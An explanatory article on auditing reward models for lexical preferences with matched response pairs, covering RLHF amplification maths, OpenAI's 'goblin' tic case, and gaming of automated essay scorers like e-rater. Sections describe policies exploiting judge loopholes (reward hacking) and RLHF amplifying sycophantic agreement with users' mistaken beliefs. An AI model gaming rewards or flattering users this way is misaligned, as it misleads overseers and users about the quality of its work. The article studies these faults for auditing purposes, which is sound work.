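# Auditing reward models for word and phrase preferences with matched response pairs

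## How reward models learn to favour particular words

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models chiefly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that follows the one in which a language model learns to write by predicting text. In RLHF, the language model being trained, which researchers call the policy, produces responses. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to produce high-scoring responses more often.

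A particular word, a stock phrase or a habit such as putting key terms in bold may raise the reward model's score for a response without making the response better, and the policy will then use it more. To look for such effects before training, an auditor can make a second version of a response that differs only in the wording being tested, and score both versions with the reward model. The two versions form a matched pair, and the difference between their scores is the reward gap.

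### From people's choices to a score

A reward model learns from preference data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which each prompt has two responses and a person (or sometimes an automatic check or another language model) marks the better one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected".

Developers then take an existing language model and replace its last layer with a scalar head, which is a single row of weights. The original layer gave a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, write the score as r(x, y) = w · h, where x is the prompt, y the response, w the row of weights and h the network's internal activation at the last token. The score is a single number for the whole response, so it doesn't show which words raised it.

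Training fits the scores to the annotators' choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer the chosen response, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln P$$

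If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the difference is 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training widens the difference to 3, P rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. If the chosen response had instead scored 1.0 and the rejected one 2.0, P would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1. The formula also doesn't include the annotator's reason for choosing, so the model can lower the loss by using any feature that helps to tell chosen from rejected responses.

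Some developers instead prompt an ordinary language model to act as a grader, giving it the candidate responses and asking for a verdict or a rating. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as a function that maps a prompt and one response to a real number, and an evaluator as one that maps a prompt and two responses to a 0 or a 1. Malik and colleagues rank both kinds in a single table, where a scalar model from the developer Skywork leads with 84.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a grader, reaches 79.5. Scalar models are easier to audit because a word that moves the score by 0.2 has a measurable effect even when it would not change a verdict.

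### When a higher score is a fault

A lexical preference is a change in reward that a word, phrase or typographic habit causes while the rest of the response stays fixed. Some lexical preferences are appropriate. For example, putting "because" before a reason shows the reader how two statements are connected, and a response is slightly worse without it. A reward model should therefore score the version with "because" higher, at least when a reason follows.

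Other words are only correlated with quality. Suppose the most accurate language model in a dataset also tends to open with "Firstly". Annotators choose its responses for their accuracy, so "Firstly" appears often in the chosen responses even though it didn't affect anyone's choice. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to reward the word itself.

A reward model can also favour a word because annotators like it. The model is then reproducing a real human preference, and whether that is an error depends on whose taste it should reflect. The people who label preference data are not the people who will read the finished model's answers, and a word that impresses annotators may irritate those readers.

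In these situations, the word is more common in the training data's chosen responses than in its rejected ones. The loss therefore treats them the same way, and a reward gap alone does not show which one applies.

### Correlations in the chosen responses

Bharadwaj and colleagues counted such imbalances in 2,500 examples from the Skywork preference data, which many open reward models use. When only one response used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

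If a reward model had no information except whether a response contained a given feature, the bonus that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss would be the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons in which the response with the feature is preferred to the one without it. That gives about 0.64 for a list and 0.18 for jargon. Real reward models have much more information, and one that could recognise quality directly would need a smaller bonus or none, but quality is harder to recognise than a list. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers published evidence that reward models typically rely on several superficial features at once, which correlate with each other and each carry some signal about quality.

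Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined what a reward model takes from its data. They used two collections of human preferences: PRISM, with 57,900 pairs and responses from 21 language models, and COMMUNITY, with 137,000 pairs in which both responses come from the same model. They trained the same small reward model, built on Llama-3.2-1B, on 25 random subsets, so that each pair was present in 20 subsets and absent from five. For each pair, they compared how well the reward model predicted the human choice when it had trained on that pair and when it had not. A large difference means that the model had memorised the pair, since it could not infer the human choice from the other pairs. They also labelled each response for 84 features, including length, politeness, emotion and compliance with the request, and fitted another model to find which of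 these features, and which facts about the users and source models, were associated with memorisation.

The reward models memorised most strongly the pairs in which users had rated one response far above the other. Ideally, they would learn general rules for these obvious cases and rely on memorisation for the subtle ones. This may be because, as calculated above, increasing the difference in reward from 1 to 3 still lowers the loss, even though the order was already right.

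The reward models also memorised accidents of how the datasets were collected. In PRISM, the strongest factor was which language model had written the response. The reward models scored some models' writing above others', broadly in line with human opinion, and they did much worse on unseen pairs when the user had rejected the response from the better-liked model. This is the imaginary "Firstly" example on a larger scale. In COMMUNITY, where authorship could provide no clue to the preferred response, the reward models picked up on a group of users who had nearly all joined in a second wave of recruitment.

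On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too heavily on simple cues, especially length and compliance. They handled the short chosen responses in PRISM, some only one word long, mostly by memorising them. During RLHF, the policy generates new text, so memorised exceptions don't help and the reward model relies on the simple cues.

The study is limited as evidence about words. None of the 84 features is an individual word, each pair was absent from only five subsets, and Verhoeven and colleagues stress that they report associations, not causes. A smaller rerun with a larger model of the same family led to the same conclusions.

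### Annotators' tastes

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) raised the idea that annotators' vocabulary passes into language models, and tested it on 201 participants in India. Juzek and Ward (2025) ran a larger test in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They took two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before preference training and one from after, had each continue 9,853 medical abstracts, and listed the words that the later version used more. The verb "underscore", for instance, rose from 4.3 to 124.9 occurrences per million words. They then built 30 pairs of abstracts, each abstract about 105 words long, with many of the listed words in one and few in the other, and recruited 400 people from countries like those where AI companies often hire annotators.

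After nearly half of the ratings were excluded for inattention, participants had picked the word-rich version 52.4% of the time. The effect is statistically significant but very small, and by the log-odds rule it would justify a bonus of about 0.10. When the word-rich version contained "nuanced", participants picked it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that annotators who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality, though they did not test this. The two abstracts in each pair were also generated separately from the same keywords, so other differences in style could account for part of the result.

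### Associations from pretraining

A reward model can favour a word before it is trained on any human choices, because it starts as a language model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in the vocabularies of ten leading reward models as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models disagreed widely and overvalued common tokens. Two of them came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

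To find the origin of this split, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The Gemma reward models favoured words about relationships, while the Llama ones favoured words about achievement and independence. The difference was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to bring the two close together, and even then reward models built on a third family, Qwen, differed from both. The original language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words before any reward training. These results concern very short answers to questions about values, and it is less clear how much the inherited preferences affect the scoring of one adjective in a 300-word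 response.

### How little skewed data is enough

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained reward models to prefer certain formats. They began with 71,600 preference pairs and deleted every example containing the format under study, either bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected one was the same response without it. After training a reward model on each mixture, they measured how often it preferred the formatted version in 200 new pairs of the same kind. A reward model that ignored formatting would prefer the formatted version about 50% of the time.

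| Skewed pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

A share of 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs were presumably enough because the reward model could learn only the format from them, and because the deletion had removed anything that might contradict them. In ordinary data, where bold text appears on both sides, 500 lopsided pairs might have less effect. In the top row, the reward model still favoured bold text even though the preference data contained none. With 200 test pairs, that preference could be partly noise, but it would also fit an association left over from pretraining.

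Graders show such preferences as well. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo as a grader, the version with bold text had a win rate of 89.5%.

### Why a high benchmark score does not rule this out

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. In most of RewardBench 2, the reward model scores one good response and three bad ones to the same prompt. Its accuracy is how often the good response gets the highest score, which would be 25% of the time by chance.

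This kind of accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Suppose a correct answer scores 6, a wrong one scores 2, and the word "crucial" adds 0.5. The correct answer scores higher whichever answer contains the word, so the benchmark counts the pair as a success. But when two answers are equally correct, the extra 0.5 can determine which one scores higher, and a policy in training produces many answers of similar quality.

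Benchmarks also contain few items that could expose the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that in the original RewardBench, the preferred response had bold text and the other response had none in 1.44% of Chat pairs, and in under 0.5% of pairs in each other category. They then trained one reward model normally and another with a penalty for rewarding bold text. The win rate for bold text was 89% with the first model and 54.5% with the second. On a version of the benchmark without the affected pairs, the two models scored 98.3 and 98.0 on Chat, and 83.1 and 83.3 on Safety. Someone comparing the models on those scores could not have told that they treated bold text so differently.

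Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) point out in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* that when a superficial feature is correlated with good responses in both the training data and the test data, relying on it helps the reward model pass the test. Only test data in which the correlation fails can reveal this reliance.

Reward models that score well on benchmarks do have such preferences. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of RewardBench 2. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it, the reverse of what a careful reader would want.

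A benchmark can miss much bigger changes than that. Puri and Prakash retrained the leading Skywork model on 1,000 pairs that marked harmful medical or financial advice as the better response. Before retraining, the model never preferred harmful advice in their test pairs. Afterwards, it did so in 88% or 98% of them, depending on the subject of the training pairs. Its RewardBench 2 score fell by only about five points and was still higher than that of an untouched model from the same developer.

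One part of RewardBench 2, called Ties, comes closer to testing for word preferences. Its 102 prompts each have several right answers, as when asking for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model loses marks if its scores differ more among the right answers than between right and wrong ones. This would catch an arbitrary preference for "red" over "green", but not a preference for one way of phrasing "red".

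The reward model with the highest benchmark score does not necessarily train the best policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to track later performance better, but they still warn against simply picking the top scorer, because in their experiments results could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

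## How training turns a small word preference into a habit

A reward gap of 0.2 is too small to change the order of most pairs in a benchmark, but in training it can raise a word's frequency from one response in a thousand to one in twenty. The increase depends on the size of the gap and on how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point.

### The effect of a constant bonus

The usual objective in RLHF is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the policy as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is β × KL, where β is a number that the developer sets and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the policy that maximises this objective:

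$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives response y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Now take a matched pair in which the response with the word scores d higher than its partner. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z(x):

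$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{with})}{\pi^*(\text{without})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{with})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{without})} \times e^{\,d/\beta}$$

Suppose the word adds d to the score of every response that contains it, and those responses otherwise score the same as the rest. Then the odds that a response contains the word (the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't) also rise by a factor of exp(d / β).

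If d is 0.2 and β is 0.05, the factor is exp(4), or about 55. A reference model that uses the word in 0.1% of its responses has odds of about 0.001. Training raises the odds to 0.055, a rate of 5.2%. The rate rises no further because the penalty for using the word more often would outweigh the extra reward.

The final rate is very sensitive to β. This table shows the final rate with d fixed at 0.2, for a word that starts in 0.1% of responses and for one that starts in one response in a million.

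| β | Odds multiplied by | Final rate, from 0.1% | Final rate, from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.73% | 0.0007% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 5.2% | 0.005% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 95.7% | 2.2% |

Developers do use β values as low as the one in the bottom row. *Reward Bias Substitution*, for example, used a β of 0.02 in its training runs. But reward models score on different scales, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A gap of 0.2 therefore means little until the auditor divides it by the β that the developer plans to use with that reward model.

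Training can turn a small word preference into a habit even when the reward model is accurate. Juzek and Ward measured a slight human liking for overused words, which would justify a bonus of about 0.10. With a β of 0.05, that bonus multiplies the odds of using such a word by about seven.

### Assumptions behind the calculation

The simple factor holds only if responses with the word are otherwise as good as responses without it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the general rule. A trait becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r / β) is higher for the reference model's responses with the trait than for those without it. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so their formulas multiply by it.) If responses containing the word tend to be worse in other respects, the word can become rarer despite its bonus. Because the exponential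 gives very high scores so much weight, a few responses with such scores can make a trait more common even when most responses with it score below average.

The formula also describes the policy after optimisation has finished. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, only approximate that policy, and a short run may stop well before reaching the predicted rate. Some developers leave out the penalty altogether, especially when a fixed rule supplies the reward, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those that the reference model can produce. In that limit, even a tiny bonus decides between two otherwise equal responses.

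### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling also favors words that the reward model prefers, but less strongly than training does. It samples n responses to each prompt from the unchanged policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Because it needs no training, it takes little compute to show what a reward model would encourage.

According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n × F^(n − 1), where F is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than that response. This factor is close to n for the best responses and close to zero for poor ones. It can never exceed n, because n draws are at most n times as likely as one draw to produce a given response. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also proves this limit. With n at 16, a word that starts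 in 0.1% of responses can reach at most 1.6%, however large its bonus, whereas training has no such limit.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately biased a reward model towards both bold text and lists. When this model selected responses, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested how best-of-16 sampling and PPO amplify a reward model's preference for the word "AI". They built a policy that tended to use "AI" in its better responses, had GPT-4.1 rank its output, and trained a reward model on the rankings. In 1,000 new pairs with otherwise similar content, the reward model scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, with an average score of 5.84, compared with 5.23 for the version without it. GPT-4.1 preferred the version without "AI" in 79.4%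 of such pairs, so the reward model had learned its preference from the word's correlation with quality. Best-of-16 raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 20% to 60%, and PPO raised it from 19% to nearly 100%.

The reward gap of 0.61 caused only part of that rise. This policy's better responses were more likely to use "AI", so selecting for quality alone would also have made the word more common. Best-of-n increased its use even with outside reward models that had no preference for it.

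Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward gap predicts if optimisation will make a trait more or less common. The trait was agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selected agreeing responses more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. Agreement is a much broader trait than the use of a word, but the result supports measuring reward gaps before optimisation begins.

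### The goblins in ChatGPT

A reward helped spread the word "goblin" through ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

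The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis traced many of them to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. The system prompt for this personality, which the model receives before a conversation, included instructions to be a playful mentor. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

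The system prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had made it worse. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

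This comparison matched outputs only by prompt. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness, so part of the higher score could have come from the jokes around the word. To isolate the word's effect, an auditor would replace "goblin" with a word such as "bug" in an otherwise unchanged output and score both versions.

The 76.2% is the share of datasets, not pairs, in which the creature words gained, whether by a little or a lot. Particle.news' *OpenAI Blames Mis-Tuned Rewards* misreports it as "76.2% of its dataset", which would be a different finding. OpenAI did not publish the size of the gain or the strength of its penalty, so outsiders cannot check the case against the exp(d / β) calculation.

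OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. In the formula, each prompt has its own optimum, so a reward under one system prompt would change nothing under another. But a real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change learned under one prompt can carry over to others. When OpenAI tracked the words during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

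In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) produced a similar spread in small models. They fine-tuned the models on responses containing "Goblin", always under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Afterwards, Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0% of its responses under that prompt and in 39.4% under other prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%.

However, the habit spread much less when they trained it under a "Playful Mentor" prompt. The rate under other prompts was then 61.9 percentage points lower on average. Across four behaviours, habits tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. This makes the spread from the Nerdy personality a little surprising, but Zhao and colleagues taught the word through examples, not rewards, and OpenAI's models had a second way to pick it up.

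The second way was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a set of responses. OpenAI included some outputs from reinforcement learning in that set. Some of these were rewarded outputs that mentioned goblins, and models trained on them mentioned goblins more often. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many instances of "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

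Each pass through such a loop starts from a higher rate than the last. Ackermann and colleagues analysed a simpler version, in which the developer repeatedly resets the reference model to the current policy and keeps training with the same reward. After k rounds, the optimum is the same as for one round with β divided by k. In the earlier example, a second round would multiply the word's odds by 55 again, raising its rate from 5.2% of responses to about 75%. OpenAI's loop ran through fine-tuning data, so it may not follow this arithmetic, but it compounds similarly.

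OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 used creature words less often. The drop alone does not show that the reward was to blame, since removing the personality's system prompt would also have reduced their use. OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this when testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

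### Preferences that training never finds

A reward model may favour many words that no policy ever overuses, because the algorithm can reinforce a word only if the policy produces it during training. In the table above, a word that starts at one in a million reaches 2.2% when β is 0.02. But a run that samples 100,000 responses would probably never generate that word, so the bonus would have no effect.

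In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on maths problems, using language models as judges to accept or reject each answer. Some judges accepted worthless answers. One accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. Yet when an ordinary policy trained against that judge, only 5 of its 76,800 responses fell into any of 14 known types of worthless answer, and it never began to exploit them.

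They then added such answers to the policy's fine-tuning data, with each type making up between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. They calculated each type's exposure by multiplying how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The policy later exploited at least one type in 12 of 33 runs. The first type it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs but the highest acceptance rate in only six, so the judge's weaknesses alone did not reliably predict which type the policy would exploit first.

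The exact figures do not apply to a word that adds 0.2 to a score, because these judges gave all-or-nothing verdicts and the training had no penalty for drift. But the model must still sample a word before a reward can reinforce it. This may also help explain the goblins, since a prompt that asks for playful language probably makes creature metaphors common enough for that to happen.

How rare a word is depends on the policy, so a reward model's preference for it can have no visible effect with one policy and become a habit with another. The effect can also appear late in a run. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two types of worthless answer, and the policy first exploited the type it produced more often. In three of the four, the policy had switched by the end of training to the other type, which the judge accepted more readily.

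## What happened when people gamed automated essay scorers

Students who take a machine-scored writing test benefit from learning what the scorer rewards, as a policy does in training. Researchers have studied how students could exploit these scorers since at least 2001. Much of this research concerns e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses to score essays on exams such as the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate school admissions test. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) reports that ETS has used e-rater since 1999.

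### How e-rater marks an essay

Ellis Page, who began developing automated essay scoring in the 1960s, accepted that a computer couldn't directly measure a quality such as apt word choice. He proposed measuring something that tends to accompany it, such as the proportion of words that are not on a list of common ones. Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT and a longtime critic of machine scoring, argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that essay scorers have hardly moved beyond this idea.

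The 2014 version of e-rater measured nine features of an essay, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list. Several count errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, and others concern organisation and sentence variety. Two are about vocabulary: one rises with the average length of the words and the other with their rarity. A linear regression combines the features into a score:

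$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1 f_1 + b_2 f_2 + \dots + b_9 f_9$$

Each f is the value of a feature and each b is a weight. ETS sets the weights so that the totals come as close as possible to the marks human readers gave a large set of essays. Good writers tend to know more rare words, so rare words earn credit, even where they make no sense. Length earns credit too. Perelman says e-rater judges development and organisation by the number of paragraphs and their average length.

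A reward model finds its own features, whereas people chose e-rater's, but both learn from human judgements.

Testing researchers call such an influence construct-irrelevant, meaning that it affects the score but has no bearing on the construct, the ability the test is designed to measure. Whether a feature is relevant depends on the test. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) point out that spelling matters in a test of writing but not in their own test, which measures skills such as teamwork.

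On the GRE, e-rater and a human reader each mark every essay, and ETS averages the two marks if they closely agree. If they don't, a second person reads the essay and ETS discards e-rater's mark. In RLHF, usually no person checks the reward model's scores before they are used, so the policy is trained on the reward model's mistakes.

### Experts who tried to mislead it

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that e-rater would mark higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers also marked the essays. The specialists found it easier to get a mark that was too high than one that was too low.

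The most detailed summary comes from the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), an American association that opposes machine scoring. According to NCTE (2013), repeating whole paragraphs earned some essays e-rater's top score of 6, though human readers marked them very low. Others got a 6 by using key phrases from the question while merely agreeing with a statement they should have analysed. Cahill and colleagues add that sophisticated vocabulary, varied sentences and discourse cues misled e-rater. Walsh and Ivan give "on the other hand" and "in the final analysis" as examples of phrases with an outsized effect.

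The essays that e-rater marked too low had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. To get a score that was too low, a specialist had to write a good essay whose merits e-rater couldn't measure. Inflating a score was easier, perhaps because repeating a paragraph takes no skill.

On essays written to mislead e-rater, human readers came within one point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater came within one point of the readers 65% of the time. The 65% figure does not indicate how well e-rater scores ordinary essays. The misleading essays also differed from one another in many ways at once, so the study could not measure the effect of a single phrase.

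ETS responded by adding flags to e-rater. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions detect this kind of repetition and send the essay to human readers.

### Replacing words with longer synonyms

Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, ran an experiment much closer to a matched-pair audit. They used a computer to replace up to 5% of the words in GRE essays, chosen at random, with longer, rarer synonyms. A student could do the same by memorising a list of substitutions. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score.

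This result is compatible with a real preference. Lengthening even one word changes the average word length, so e-rater's weighted sum should have moved slightly in nearly every essay. The unchanged scores had presumably been rounded to whole marks.

Suppose the synonyms raised every unrounded score by 0.15, and the original scores were evenly spread between one whole mark and the next. After rounding, about 15% of the essays would gain a full mark and the rest would stay the same. The effect would therefore not show in most individual essays, but the average over a large set would still rise by about 0.15. A reward model's score is usually not rounded, so a policy in training would gain the full 0.15 each time it used such synonyms.

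The edits were also small. Perelman notes that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. In a linear model, the score increase from average word length is proportional to the number of letters added, so if lengthening ten words adds 0.15 to the score, lengthening a hundred words by the same amount each would add 1.5. The word rarity feature may respond differently. Its e-rater label, NWF_MEDIAN, suggests that it is a median, which hardly changes when 5% of the words are replaced but can change a lot when half of them are.

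### Score lift

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, offered a general way to measure how easily a scorer can be gamed. Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019) describe a closely related method, which ETS patented, in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming*. They observe that companies typically judge a scorer by its agreement with human markers, which does not show whether a test taker can raise the score without improving the answer.

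Their method scores a set of responses, applies the same edit to every one, and scores them all again. The score lift is the average change:

$$\text{lift}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\text{Score}\big(s(R_i)\big) - \text{Score}(R_i)\Big]$$

N is the number of responses, R_i is one of them, and s(R_i) is the same response after the edit. If three responses score 2, 3 and 4 before the edit and 2, 4 and 4 after it, the score lift is one third of a point. For a reward model, the score lift is the average reward gap over a set of matched pairs.

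Human opinion does not appear in the formula. A positive lift shows a fault only if the edit adds nothing of value, so Higgins and colleagues chose edits that clearly don't. They tested them on three scoring engines, labelled JZ, LT and XC, with ten prompts. Higgins and Heilman's study used three open-source engines that had done best in a public competition for scoring short answers, and these appear to be the same ones. The edits came in increasing doses:

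| Edit | Doses |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole response | 0, 1 or 2 extra times |
| Add words from the prompt | 0, 15 or 30 words |
| Add general academic words | 0, 5, 15, 20, 25 or 30 words |

There are 54 ways to combine these doses, including the one that leaves the response unchanged. For each engine and prompt, the researchers looked for the combination with the highest lift.

Repeating the response twice raised JZ's scores by 0.18 points on average and had less effect on the other two engines. Adding words from the prompt raised scores on all three engines, with the largest increase on JZ. On four of the ten prompts, the best combinations raised JZ's scores by an average of more than a point.

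The gap between 0.18 and more than 1 overstates the benefit of combining edits, because the first figure is an average over prompts and the second comes from the four worst cases. Picking the best of so many combinations also favours those that did well partly by luck, so an auditor who searches this way should measure the winning combination again on new responses. Even so, a test of repetition alone would have made JZ look much safer than it was.

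Adding more edits and doses soon produces too many combinations to test. Higgins and colleagues suggest search methods that skip unpromising ones. For instance, if four repetitions score lower than three, the program doesn't need to try five, six or seven. This shortcut could miss a higher score if the score fell and then rose again.

The same edits had different effects on the three engines' scores, and Higgins and Heilman concluded that you can't tell how easy an engine is to game from its design alone. The same is probably true of reward models, since Christian and colleagues found that two from the same developer can prefer different words, such as "Love" and "Freedom".

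### BABEL's fluent nonsense

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, to test how well a meaningless essay could score. It takes one to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking paragraphs full of transitions and long, rare words, with sentences such as "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" The team based the design largely on ETS's published description of e-rater's features and finished it in four weeks, meeting once a week.

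BABEL's essays got high scores from all four engines that the team could access. To test e-rater, Perelman paid for a GRE practice website that scored essays from 1 to 6. The site's feedback on top-scoring essays was that they took "a clear and insightful position on the issue".

Of the 38 essays that received a score, 16 got a 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4. Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*, lists the length of each one, and sorting them by length reveals a pattern:

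| Length in words | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481 to 536 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558 to 858 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 896 to 998 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

BABEL normally wrote about 500 words because some of the other scoring engines had a word limit. To make longer essays for e-rater, Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs together. This doubled the length while keeping the vocabulary and style much the same, and the typical score rose from 4 to 5 or 6. The rare words therefore do not account for the top marks by themselves, since the extra length raised the scores above 4.

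This helps reconcile Perelman's results with those of Bejar and colleagues. Bejar and colleagues replaced one word in twenty, which moved one or two features slightly, and rounding hid most of the change. Perelman's BABEL pushed vocabulary, transitions, grammar and length towards high scores all at once, and a linear model adds these contributions. The experiments of Higgins and colleagues fall in between, because their changes were moderate but had a much larger effect when combined.

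A policy being optimised can also make more than a small edit, because nothing limits it to one rewarded word per response. An audit that adds "crucial" once may find a small reward gap and miss what happens when the word appears five times, in bold, in a longer answer. Testing repeated uses and combinations of features is particularly important with a reward model because it isn't linear, so the effect of five uses can't be calculated from the effect of one.

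### A detector, and an objection

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, used BABEL to generate more than 100,000 essays. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version, with new features for coherence, grammaticality and the use of source material, gave somewhat lower scores on some tests. The researchers acknowledged that these scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

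They then compared e-rater's features in BABEL essays and in genuine student essays with similar scores. On all five writing tasks in the study, the values for vocabulary sophistication did not overlap, because BABEL's words were rarer than those in any genuine essay. The rare words had not lowered BABEL's scores, because e-rater adds up the feature values without checking whether they are normal.

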